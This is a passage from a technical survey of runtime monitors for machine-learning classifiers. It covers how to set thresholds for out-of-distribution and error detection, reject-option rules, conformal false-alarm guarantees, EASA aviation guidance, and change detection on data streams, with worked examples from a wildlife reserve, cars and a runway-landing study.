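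Setting a threshold is harder than ranking the images. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the middle half of the familiar images had sums between −153 and −123, and the middle half of the Tiny ImageNet images had sums between −121 and −79. A threshold of −122 would work fairly well, but nobody could guess that number without seeing familiar images. MSP has a scale that is easier to read, but 0.90, which looks like a natural threshold, would have accepted almost half of the Tiny ImageNet images.

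Begon and Geurts therefore suggest collecting live cases and labelling a few. Without labels, the operator has to make an assumption, such as what share of inputs is unfamiliar. If the reserve expects 2% unknown animals, it can flag the 20 most suspicious of every 1,000 photographs. If the true share is 10%, it will miss 80 of the 100 unknown animals even if every flag is correct.

DART, the 2026 method from the previous section, needs no training data or scale guessed in advance, but it needs a good share of the images in the live stream to be unfamiliar. It also has to keep updating itself, which creates a different risk.

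### Fixed and self-updating detectors

*Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a detector trained in advance from one that learns online. An engineer can deploy the detector trained in advance like any other model, because it always gives the same input the same score. An online detector has a state, such as a running mean, that the software must save and restore. If four servers each keep their own running mean, one may flag a photograph that another passes.

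A self-updating detector can also learn to accept the problem it should report. Suppose a car's monitor follows one feature of the camera image, $x$, and after each frame updates its running mean $m$:

$$m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,x$$

The monitor flags a frame when $x$ is more than 3 units from $m$. Suppose mud hits the lens and moves $x$ by 10 units. The monitor flags the next frame, but each update closes 1% of the gap between $x$ and $m$. After 120 frames, or four seconds at 30 frames a second, the gap is 10 × 0.99¹²⁰, just under 3, and the flags stop even though the lens is still muddy.

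Updating the mean only from accepted frames prevents this, but it doesn't help with slow changes. If dirt builds up and moves the feature by 0.02 units per frame, the running mean lags behind by at most 0.02/0.01 = 2 units. The monitor never flags a frame, even though the feature has moved 20 units after 1,000 frames, twice as far as with the mud.

A fixed detector with the same threshold would flag the dirt after about 150 frames, but it might also flag every sunset. One remedy is to run both detectors and use the fixed one to limit how far the running mean can move without a person's approval. That person then has to decide which changes are harmless, a problem the section on data streams takes up.

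Klaise and colleagues also describe a way to attach detectors without slowing the model. The model answers each request while the software sends copies of the request and the answer to separate detectors. This is convenient for finding outliers and drift, but the user may already have the answer by the time a detector flags a problem, so a system that must withhold bad predictions has to wait for the score before answering.

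### What to redo after a change

A threshold applies to only one version of the whole system. If a new version of the reserve's classifier produces logits half as large as the old ones, its predictions and accuracy stay the same. But the photograph of an ordinary deer with logits (4, 1, 0) now has (2, 0.5, 0), and its MSP falls from 0.936 to 0.736. With the old threshold of 0.90, the monitor now sends it to the ranger.

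After retraining, the engineer has to recompute everything that depends on the features, including class means, covariance matrices and stored neighbours. The engineer also has to reset the threshold and, if the monitor is meant to catch wrong predictions, work out again which test cases the model gets wrong. The same applies when preprocessing changes, for example when the software crops or compresses photographs differently, because the network then receives different inputs even though its weights are the same.

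A threshold's false alarm rate can change when the population changes, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 3% of correctly labelled deer and 13% of correctly labelled boar. With 80% deer and 20% boar, the false alarm rate is 5%. If the reserve moves its cameras to a marsh where the shares are reversed, the rate rises to 11%, even though each species looks the same as before.

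Resetting the threshold is enough only if the score still ranks good predictions above bad ones. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, states the condition. Let $A(t)$ be the accuracy of the predictions with a score of at least $t$. If the operator raises the threshold from $t_1$ to $t_2$, and $w$ is the share of the accepted cases that remain, then

$$A(t_1) = w\,A(t_2) + (1-w)\,A_{\text{dropped}}.$$

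Accuracy therefore rises only if predictions on the dropped cases are less accurate than those on the remaining ones. As Doku admits, this is little more than a requirement that confidence mean what its name suggests, but the operator can test it on recent labelled cases.

Doku tested it on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The confidence score was based on how many earlier ratings the system had for the user, the film or both. The ensemble score was the disagreement among five models. The table shows the typical error of the remaining predictions (the root mean squared error, in rating points) as the system withheld more of the least confident ones.

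| Score and test data | 0% withheld | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating counts, new users | 1.057 | 1.034 | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.015 | 1.012 |
| Rating counts, later ratings | 1.027 | 1.023 | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.034 | 1.035 |
| Random choice, later ratings | 1.027 | 1.028 | 1.026 | 1.024 | 1.025 | 1.028 |
| Ensemble, later ratings | 1.024 | 1.014 | 1.008 | 1.003 | 1.004 | 1.001 |

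Counts worked for new users, where the main problem was missing data. They failed on later ratings, probably because a long history is weak evidence of whether somebody's taste has changed. When a quarter of those predictions were withheld, the remaining ones had a larger error than the full set. Changing the threshold only selects another column in the same row, so the operator needs a different score. But the differences are small, and the random row shows that some of them are noise.

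Doku also trained a classifier to find "exceptions", the 5% of ratings with the largest errors in the training data. The classifier predicted exceptions poorly on three kinds of shifted data, where its AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.62, down from about 0.71 on the training data. The share of ratings that counted as exceptions also roughly tripled. Doku attributes this to the shift, but that is probably only part of the reason, because a model usually makes smaller errors on the ratings it was fitted to than on any new ones.

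### What can follow a flag

Flagging a prediction is useful only if the system can then do something better than use it. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitoring don't investigate how the system responds to a flag.

The simplest response to a doubtful photograph is to abstain, which here means leaving it out of the reserve's count. But if the monitor flags 13% of boar and 3% of deer, the count will understate boar relative to deer. Human review avoids this if someone has time to check every flagged photograph. If the monitor flags 200 photographs a day and the ranger can check 50, the reserve needs a rule for the other 150.

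A fallback model has to be better than the main model on the flagged cases, which may be hard for it too. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged predictions are wrong, against 5% of all predictions, so the monitor is finding errors. If the fallback model is wrong on 50 of the same 100, using it adds ten errors. A fallback with the same three classes can't correctly classify an animal of an unknown species.

Some systems can get better evidence or give a less specific answer. Ferreira and colleagues mention switching to a backup sensor, taking a higher-resolution look, and replacing a doubtful choice between "car" and "truck" with "vehicle". The last option works when the system would treat a car and a truck the same way.

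Moving machines often need a safe stop or a simpler controller to fall back on. One published design switches from a learned controller to a simple, safe one when it detects unsafe behaviour. This is difficult if the simple controller also needs a neural network to detect the road. The usual alternatives are to hand control to the driver or brake hard, and both can be dangerous. If a driver takes five seconds to respond, a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 150 metres in that time, and an emergency stop on a motorway may cause a collision.

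For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing the monitor inside the complete system. In one simulator study, researchers could run the same drives with and without the monitor and count the dangerous situations it avoided. Tests on single images can't measure this, because some errors, such as mistaking a tree for a street lamp, may not affect the driving.

### What aviation guidance expects

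The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, sets out detailed expectations in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published as Issue 02 in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper describes itself as a first set of objectives and not as definitive guidance, so these are not yet binding rules. It expects the company applying for approval to design the system so that it can:

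- indicate the level of confidence in the model's output, based on measurements or on an estimate of the uncertainty (EXP-04);
- monitor whether the inputs stay within the conditions for which the system was designed, in both range and distribution (EXP-05);
- monitor whether the outputs stay within the specified performance limits (EXP-06);
- monitor whether the confidence stays within the specified level (EXP-07).

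Another objective, EXP-08, is to record the results of this monitoring. Together, the objectives cover both unusual inputs and doubtful predictions, so a single score would rarely be enough. Checking the distribution of inputs also requires many cases, while a range check needs only one. None of the objectives prescribes a particular score or sets a numerical limit for false alarms or misses.

If the other evidence leaves too much risk, EASA says the applicant should add another layer of protection (SRM-01 and SRM-02). For example, the applicant could monitor the model's output, disable the AI system when necessary and recover with a traditional backup, or let the user switch the function off. The safety assessment may require this protection to be independent of the model, which makes sense because monitors based on a network's own activations can fail along with it.

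The monitoring duties continue after approval. Under provision ORG-03, the organization should use recorded data to look for problems in service and fix them. When an applicant changes or reuses a model, some earlier evidence may still count, but EASA's table shows that the confidence, monitoring and recording objectives apply again for all four kinds of change it lists.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It asks whether the expected human role, including training, alerting, override and recovery, is realistic in abnormal operations. Using a monitor that hands control to a pilot therefore requires evidence that the pilot can take over in time.

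Formal rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act, and in June 2026 it published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. According to *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article from Halldale, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants the way AI systems produce their outputs to be transparent and open to scrutiny, including after a failure. A self-updating detector makes such scrutiny harder, because investigators can reproduce its score for an input only if the software also recorded the detector's state at that moment.

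## Choosing a threshold: missed failures against discarded good predictions

A stricter threshold catches more bad cases but also discards more good predictions. The share of flags that are correct depends on both the threshold and how common bad cases are. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of anomalous inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The table shows the results for 100,000 inputs.

| Share anomalous | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
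|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1% | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The score and the threshold are the same in every row. If $\pi$ is the share of anomalies, $t$ the share of them that the monitor catches and $f$ its false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A test set that is half anomalies is a poor guide to how many of a monitor's alarms will be correct in use. If only 0.1% of inputs are anomalies, and the monitor catches 95% of them with a 5% false alarm rate, about one in 54 flags is a real anomaly. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%.

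### When is a flag worth its cost?

Low precision can be acceptable if misses are expensive enough. Let $p$ be the probability that a prediction is wrong, $c_{\mathrm{FA}}$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_{\mathrm{miss}}$ the cost of a miss. Accepting the prediction has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\mathrm{miss}}$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\mathrm{FA}}$. Flagging is cheaper when

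$$p > \frac{c_{\mathrm{FA}}}{c_{\mathrm{FA}} + c_{\mathrm{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. In the example with 1% anomalies, the total loss without a monitor is 1,000 × 19 = 19,000 units, and the monitor reduces it to 4,950 + 50 × 19 = 5,900. With 0.1% anomalies, the loss without a monitor is only 1,900 units, and the monitor raises it to 5,090. The monitor can still be worth using, but only with a threshold that flags fewer, more suspicious cases.

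The 5% limit applies to the probability that an input is anomalous, which for a given score depends on the share of anomalies among all inputs. Suppose a score is equally common among anomalies and ordinary inputs. An input with that score has a 50% chance of being anomalous in a balanced test set, but a 1% chance when 1% of inputs are anomalous. For the probability to exceed 5%, a score has to be about 5 times as common among anomalies as among ordinary inputs when anomalies make up 1% of inputs, and about 53 times as common when they make up 0.1%.

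Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on classifiers that may decline to answer, assumes that every rejection has the same cost $c_{\mathrm{rej}}$, whether or not the prediction was right. ("Rejection" is this literature's word for flagging, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) divides such a system into a predictor and a rejector.) Under this rule, the monitor should reject when $p > c_{\mathrm{rej}}/c_{\mathrm{miss}}$. This suits the reserve, because a ranger spends a minute on each flagged photograph whatever it shows. The first rule suits a system in which flagging a wrong prediction has no cost. The two thresholds are close when a miss has a much higher cost than a flag. At a ratio of 19, Chow's rule gives 5.3% and the first rule gives 5%. At a ratio of 2, they give 50% and 33%.

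Both rules need a score that matches the actual probability of error. An engineer who uses 1 − MSP for $p$ would accept every photograph with an MSP above 0.95. But if predictions with an MSP near 0.97 are wrong 8% of the time, the monitor should flag those photographs. The engineer can check for this by grouping labelled validation photographs by MSP and measuring the error rate in each group.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to a flag. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser cannot tell the two apart, and a car that stopped for every object would hardly be usable. A system that can either slow down or stop can have a separate threshold for each response. For instance, suppose the harm is 1 unit for a needless slowdown, 40 for a needless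 stop and 100 for a collision, and either response would prevent the collision. Slowing down is then worthwhile above a collision risk of about 1%, and stopping only above about 29%. Slowing down is always the better choice in this example, so the car needs the stopping threshold only for collisions that slowing down won't prevent.

### Extending the rule to unfamiliar inputs

Chow's rule assumes that every input comes from the training distribution. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) extends it to a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. Let $\pi$ now be the share of OOD inputs, and let $p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)$ be the probability densities of input $x$ under the ID and OOD distributions. The expected loss from label errors on an ID input is $r(x)$, which equals the error probability if every error has a loss of 1.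 The loss is $c$ for flagging an ID input, $a$ for accepting an OOD input, and $d$ for flagging an OOD input, with $d < a$.

The best decision at each $x$ comes from comparing two sums:

1. Accepting has a cost proportional to $(1-\pi)\,p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)\,r(x) + \pi\,p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)\,a$.
2. Flagging has a cost proportional to $(1-\pi)\,p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)\,c + \pi\,p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)\,d$.
3. Dividing both by $(1-\pi)\,p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$ and rearranging shows that the monitor should accept when

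$$r(x) + b\,\frac{p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)} \le c, \qquad b = (a-d)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If there are no OOD inputs, $b$ is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. Suppose the reserve assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong label, 1 to counting an unknown animal, and 0.1 to any check by a ranger. If 2% of the animals are unknown, $b$ is 0.9 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.018, and the limit $c$ is 0.1.

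| Photograph | $r(x)$ | $p_{\mathrm{out}}/p_{\mathrm{in}}$ | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boar | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.014 | Accept |
| Blurred animal, deer or fox | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.159 | Flag |
| Badger that looks to the network like a boar | 0.01 | 20 | 0.377 | Flag |
| Slightly blurred and slightly unusual animal | 0.06 | 3 | 0.115 | Flag |

The last photograph would pass a separate limit of 0.1 on each term, but its combined risk is too high. This favors adding the two scores over giving each its own threshold, provided both are accurate.

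*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the same kind of rule and shows why MSP cannot replace it. A classifier that has never seen a badger divides all its probability among deer, boar and fox. Suppose a photograph has a 90% chance of showing a badger, 9% a boar and 0.5% each a deer or a fox. A classifier with perfect probabilities for the known classes rescales the last three to add up to 1, so it gives boar a probability of 90%. It would give boar the same probability if the photograph certainly showed a known animal and that animal had a 90% chance of being a boar, so no threshold on MSP can separate the two cases.

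Franc and his co-authors illustrate the same problem with an example in which three overlapping bell curves represent the known classes. The OOD inputs form a narrow curve at the centre of one of them, where the classifier is fairly confident. The monitor had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. No threshold on $r$ alone met both limits. With the density ratio alone, 15.7% of the accepted ID inputs were misclassified, and the best weighted sum of the two lowered this to 13.3%.

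### What the extended rule requires

To use the rule, an engineer must know the costs, the share of OOD inputs, the error probability and the density ratio. The ratio is the hardest to obtain because it depends on the distribution of inputs that nobody has collected. A ratio estimated from one kind of OOD input may be useless for another.

Costs can also be hard to state in a common unit. Franc and colleagues offer a version without them, in which the operator sets the minimum share of ID inputs and the maximum share of OOD inputs to accept, and the monitor makes as few errors as possible within those limits. The best monitor still thresholds a sum, $r(x) + \mu\,p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$. This version doesn't need $\pi$ either, but setting the weight $\mu$ and the threshold requires labelled examples that include OOD inputs.

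In practice, existing scores replace the two unknown quantities, such as MSP for errors and nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) for unfamiliarity. Combining these two scores helped very little on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and 80% of ID images accepted, the error rate among those ID images was 0.676% with MSP, 0.665% with KNN and 0.652% with both, so the combination made about two fewer errors than MSP per 10,000 accepted ID images. However, the worst method in the comparison set the limit on accepted OOD images, so these error rates do not reflect any benefit from rejecting more OOD images than that limit required.

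Narasimhan and colleagues propose a way to estimate the density ratio from unlabelled live data:

1. Train a model to tell the training photographs from live ones. Its output gives the ratio $\rho(x) = p_{\mathrm{live}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$.
2. Let $q$ be the share of live photographs that are familiar. Then $p_{\mathrm{live}} = q\,p_{\mathrm{in}} + (1-q)\,p_{\mathrm{out}}$.
3. Take some photographs that are certainly ordinary, so that $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ is zero there. On these, $\rho$ equals $q$, and its average is an estimate of $q$.
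4. For any other photograph, calculate $p_{\mathrm{out}}/p_{\mathrm{in}} = (\rho - q)/(1-q)$.

If $q$ is 0.9 and a photograph has $\rho$ = 1.4, its density ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5. But if the engineer estimates $q$ as 0.95, the computed ratio is 0.45/0.05 = 9. The divisor $1-q$ is small when unfamiliar inputs are rare, so a small error in $q$ can change the estimate a lot. These are also the deployments where false alarms are the biggest problem.

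Narasimhan and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and an unlabelled sample containing 10% OOD images. They counted an accepted OOD image as three times as bad as a wrong label and averaged the result over different rejection rates. When the sample and the test set contained the same kind of OOD images, the method beat MSP on all seven datasets and was the best of eleven methods on five. When the kinds differed, simpler versions that combined two existing scores often did better.

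Those simpler versions can also fail badly. On ImageNet, combining MSP with a score based on the size of the feature vector was worse than MSP alone on all eight OOD datasets. Another combination, which used the part of the feature vector outside the directions common in training, was better than MSP on five datasets and worse on three. The formula is optimal only with the true density ratio, so with a poor substitute it can be better to leave the second term out.

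### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To choose a threshold, an operator also needs to measure how the monitor affects the system. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three quantities for this. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test cases $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, let $m(x_i)$ be 1 if the monitor flags $x_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

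$$\text{Safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,[f(x_i) \ne y_i \text{ and } m(x_i) = 1]$$

$$\text{Residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,[f(x_i) \ne y_i \text{ and } m(x_i) = 0]$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } m(x_i) = 1]$$

Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are all shares of all inputs, so an availability cost of 0.05 means that the monitor discarded a good prediction on 5% of inputs. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the classifier's error rate. If the classifier in the 1% example is wrong on every anomaly and right on every other input, the safety gain is 0.0095, the residual hazard 0.0005 and the availability cost 0.0495. With a cost of 19 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the expected cost per input is 19 × 0.0005 + 0.0495 = 0.059, which matches the total of 5,900 for 100,000 inputs.

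These formulas count every error equally, but a car that reads a stop sign as a 30 speed limit is in more danger than one that reads a 30 limit as 20 (an example from Guerin and colleagues). The general definitions account for this difference by comparing the safety of the whole system with and without the monitor. The safety gain can then be negative, because wrongly rejecting a prediction can itself be dangerous.

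Guerin and colleagues give the example of a drone that loses track of its position over a city and has to land. A network labels each pixel of an aerial image with a class such as road, building or low vegetation, and the software proposes circular landing zones without roads or buildings. The monitor examines each zone again at a higher resolution and rejects it if it finds a forbidden pixel. If no zone remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is, so rejecting a safe zone may bring it down on a road. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they counted only how many unsafe zones it caught, but about a third when they scored the place the drone finally selected.

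They found a similar difference with a simulated car and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car when an image had low contrast or when detections were inconsistent from one frame to the next. Measured per frame, its safety gain was 0.187 and its availability cost was only 0.065. But a stop ended the drive, so one false alarm could eliminate all the remaining frames. In 53 simulations with disturbed images, 15% would have ended in an accident without the monitor. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but reduced driving time by 80%.

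Dangerous errors are also much rarer than errors in general, which again lowers precision. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2025) tested monitors that predict an object detector's errors on dashcam images from conditions such as weather, time of day and blur. When only missed cars in the region directly ahead counted as hazards, the published shares correspond to about 13 hazardous images in the test set. A neural-network monitor caught about 11 of them, but its availability cost was 0.77, so only about one flag in 160 was correct. The paper's own monitor, which uses readable rules, had an availability cost of 0.03 but caught none.

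That monitor had the lowest safety gain of all the monitors, both for hazardous misses and for missed objects in general, although the abstract says it increased safety more than its rivals. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little hazard left to remove, because they had already excluded the conditions in which the network was unreliable. That would explain a small gain but doesn't support the claim in the abstract. They also trained the monitors to predict any missed object, so a flag for a harmless miss counted as a false alarm in this test.

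### What three monitors did for a landing aircraft

The runway study by Dario and colleagues, published in April 2026, shows how much a monitor can reduce availability. An earlier section compared two of its monitors, one for unusual image properties and one for unusual network outputs. A third monitor runs before both and checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range for a normal approach. The network is a small object detector trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the 2,212 test images show other runways. A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least 70% of their combined area. Any missed runway or false detection makes the whole image an error.

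Using all three monitors together reduced the residual hazard from 0.202 without a monitor to 0.105, so they caught about half of the errors, at an availability cost of 0.311. Dario and colleagues present this as evidence that the monitors complement one another, but a monitor that rejects many images will catch many errors even by chance. The table compares each result with the errors that would be caught by rejecting the same number of images at random. All columns except the last are shares of all test images.

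| Monitor | Rejected | Errors caught | Errors caught at random | Good predictions discarded | Error rate of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Flight position and attitude | 20.5% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network outputs | 10.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

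Only the monitor on the network's outputs did much better than random rejection. With all three monitors, the hazard fell by half mainly because the system used far fewer images. The network's predictions on the images it still accepted were almost as likely to be wrong as before, and the system discarded 39% of the good predictions.

Weighing misses against false alarms (discarded good predictions) makes the result look even less favourable. If all misses are equally bad and all false alarms are equally bad, the three monitors are worth using only when a miss is at least 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is more than about 4.6 times as bad, rejecting every image is better than using the monitors. An airline would probably consider a wrong runway position much worse than that, in which case the right response is to improve the network or leave it out.

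The drop in availability overstates the loss in two ways. The system isn't designed for images outside the normal approach, so the first monitor should reject them even if the network finds the runway. An aircraft also takes many images during a landing, and losing one may not matter if the next is usable. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that availability remains too low for safety-critical use.

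They then damaged the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. In five of these 15 tests, the monitor of image properties rejected every image. The results for fog are more informative, because the network itself performed fairly well on foggy images.

| Fog | Images the network got wrong | Images rejected | Wrong and accepted | Good predictions discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
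| Light | 24.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% | 31.1% |
| Medium | 26.1% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 58.7% |
| Heavy | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 66.6% |

In heavy fog, the monitor removed nearly all the hazard by discarding 94% of the good predictions. About 30% of the images it rejected were errors, which is about the same as the error rate across all the images. The monitor on the network's outputs rejected only 17% of the foggy images, and nearly half of those were errors, but it missed far more errors in total and left a residual hazard of 0.213.

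Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such damage is rare in practice. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor but less so for fog. The effect of these rejections may be small when averaged over all landings, but a crew landing in fog would lose the system almost completely.

### Guaranteeing a false alarm rate

An operator who can't state the costs or collect anomalies may still want to limit false alarms. Conformal p-values, a statistical technique that works with any score, can do this using only held-out normal data. Suppose a higher score means more trust, and the engineer has scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for $n$ normal photographs that played no part in training. The p-value of a new photograph with score $s$ is

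$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le s\}}{n+1},$$

where # means "the number of". The monitor flags the photograph if $p \le \alpha$, and at most a share $\alpha$ of normal photographs will then be false alarms on average.

For example, with 99 normal photographs and a limit of 5%, the monitor flags a new photograph if at most four of the 99 have a score as low as its own. If the new photograph is also normal and comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all the scores, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest five. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score.

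The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a low limit needs a lot of data. With nine photographs it is 10%, so a monitor with a 5% limit would never flag anything. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 normal photographs. The guarantee holds on average over the possible sets of held-out photographs. With a 5% limit and one particular set of 99, the true false alarm rate would typically be between about 3% and 7%. With 999, it would be much closer to 5%.

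Conformal p-values do not limit misses. A random number used as the score would satisfy the same guarantee, but the monitor would then catch only 5% of the badgers.

The guarantee fails when normal data shift, because new photographs are then no longer equally likely to take any place in the order of scores. Suppose all the held-out photographs date from summer, and snow lowers the scores of ordinary animals. If 20% of normal winter photographs score below the fifth-lowest summer score, the false alarm rate is 20%. Moving the cameras to the marsh, with its different mix of deer and boar, could have the same effect.

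New winter photographs would restore the guarantee, but somebody has to confirm that they are normal. Suppose the engineer uses 999 recent photographs without checking them, and the 20 with the lowest scores show badgers. The monitor flags any new photograph whose score would rank among the lowest 50, but badgers fill 20 of those places. The false alarm rate therefore falls to about 3%, and the lower threshold causes the monitor to miss more of the less obvious badgers.

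### Adjusting the threshold with human feedback

People who review flagged cases produce labels that the operator can use to adjust the threshold. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) studies this approach. At the reserve, the ranger's checks show how many flags were false alarms, so the reserve can measure the monitor's precision without extra work. But the ranger doesn't see the accepted photographs, so the reserve can't measure misses from these checks.

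One cautious procedure is to send every photograph to the ranger at first and relax the threshold only when there is enough evidence. If the reserve wants to accept at most 5% of unknown animals, the engineer picks a candidate threshold in advance and waits for the ranger to find unknown animals. If more than 5% of unknown animals scored above the threshold, the chance that 59 in a row all scored below it would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. So if the first 59 all score below it, the engineer can adopt the threshold with about 95% confidence.

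The wait again depends on how rare the animals are. To find 59 photographs that show them, the ranger has to check about 2,950 if the animals appear in 2% of photographs, and about 59,000 if they appear in 0.1%. An engineer who tries many thresholds, or repeats the test after each new label and stops as soon as it passes, needs a stricter test, because otherwise the chance of adopting a bad threshold is higher than 5%.

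Once the monitor starts accepting some photographs without review, the ranger should also check a random sample of them. Suppose the monitor flags 1,000 of 10,000 photographs in a month, including 150 of badgers, and the ranger checks 2% of the other 9,000. Each badger photograph found in that sample of 180 represents 50 among the 9,000. If the ranger finds one, the estimated miss rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%. The estimate would be 0% if the ranger found none and 40% if the ranger found two, so one month's sample is too small to justify changing the threshold.

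Feedback from several months gives a better estimate only if the cases remain similar. If wolves move into the reserve, a threshold based on badgers may be wrong for them, and older labels will make the monitor look safer than it is. The engineer can give recent labels more weight, which makes the estimate adjust to the wolves faster but also makes it noisier.

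## False alarms and detection delay on a data stream

A false alarm rate that seems low for a single input can be too high for a stream. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary frames raises 108 false alarms an hour, or one every 33 seconds. Reducing this to one false alarm in ten hours of driving would require a rate of about one in a million frames. Setting a threshold for that rate with conformal p-values would take about a million held-out ordinary frames.

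Flagging a frame is also different from concluding that the stream has changed. A bird that crosses the lens may deserve a flag, but the next frame will be normal. The stream can also change while the monitor still accepts most frames. If dirt on the lens raises the share of flagged frames from 0.1% to 1%, the monitor still accepts 99% of frames, but 10,000 frames now contain about 100 flags instead of 10. An engineer can detect this change only by looking at many frames together.

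Let $T$ be the time of the first alarm and $\tau$ the time of the change. The mean time to a false alarm, or average run length, is the expected value of $T$ on a stream that never changes. Detection delay is $T - \tau$, and researchers often average it over the runs with no alarm before the change. A stricter threshold increases both the mean time to a false alarm and the average detection delay.

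### Requiring several flags in a row

A simple way to get fewer false alarms is to wait for $k$ flagged frames in a row. If the monitor flags each frame independently with probability $p$, the expected number of frames until the first such run is

$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{p^k}.$$

The same formula gives the detection delay when $p$ is the flag rate after the change. The monitor in the table flags 0.1% of ordinary frames.

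| Flags in a row | Mean time to a false alarm | Mean delay if 50% of frames are flagged after the change | Mean delay if 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 seconds | 0.07 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 2 | 9.3 hours | 0.2 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| 3 | 386 days | 0.5 seconds | 37 seconds |

Waiting for three flags is well worth the delay when a change is obvious, but it adds 37 seconds when the change is subtle. A problem that lasts only two frames never causes an alarm.

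The 386-day figure also assumes that frames are independent, which video frames aren't. If low sun causes a false flag in one frame, it will probably cause another in the next. Suppose the monitor still flags 0.1% of ordinary frames, but each flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 108 flags an hour then come in about 11 bursts, and 81% of the bursts last at least three frames. The car gets almost nine false alarms an hour instead of one every 386 days.

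Requiring an unbroken run also wastes evidence, because one unflagged frame resets the count. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from 1954, keeps a running total instead:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the observation's likelihood after the change to its likelihood before. If the change raises the flag rate from 0.1% to 10%, a flagged frame adds ln(0.1/0.001), or 4.6, to the total, and an unflagged one subtracts about 0.1. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, so five flags scattered over a second or two can be enough to trigger it.

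CUSUM's delay is close to the shortest that any method can achieve. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), if the mean time to a false alarm must be at least $A$, the shortest possible delay grows like $\log A / D$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the data are before and after the change. In this example $D$ is about 0.37 per frame. For a mean time of 386 days, the limit is roughly 57 frames, or 1.9 seconds, compared with 37 seconds for three flags in a row. Accepting a false alarm every 9.3 hours would shorten the delay by only 19 frames. But CUSUM gets this close to the limit only if the frames are independent and the engineer knows both flag rates, and the rate after a change is usually unknown.

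### The four steps of a stream monitor

Most monitors for data streams follow the same four steps, which *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) takes from an earlier review. The paper's example is a model that identifies skin lesions in photographs. The clinic has no diagnoses to compare with the predictions, but it wants to know quickly about problems such as malfunctioning equipment.

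1. Choose a window of recent cases, such as the last 100 photographs.
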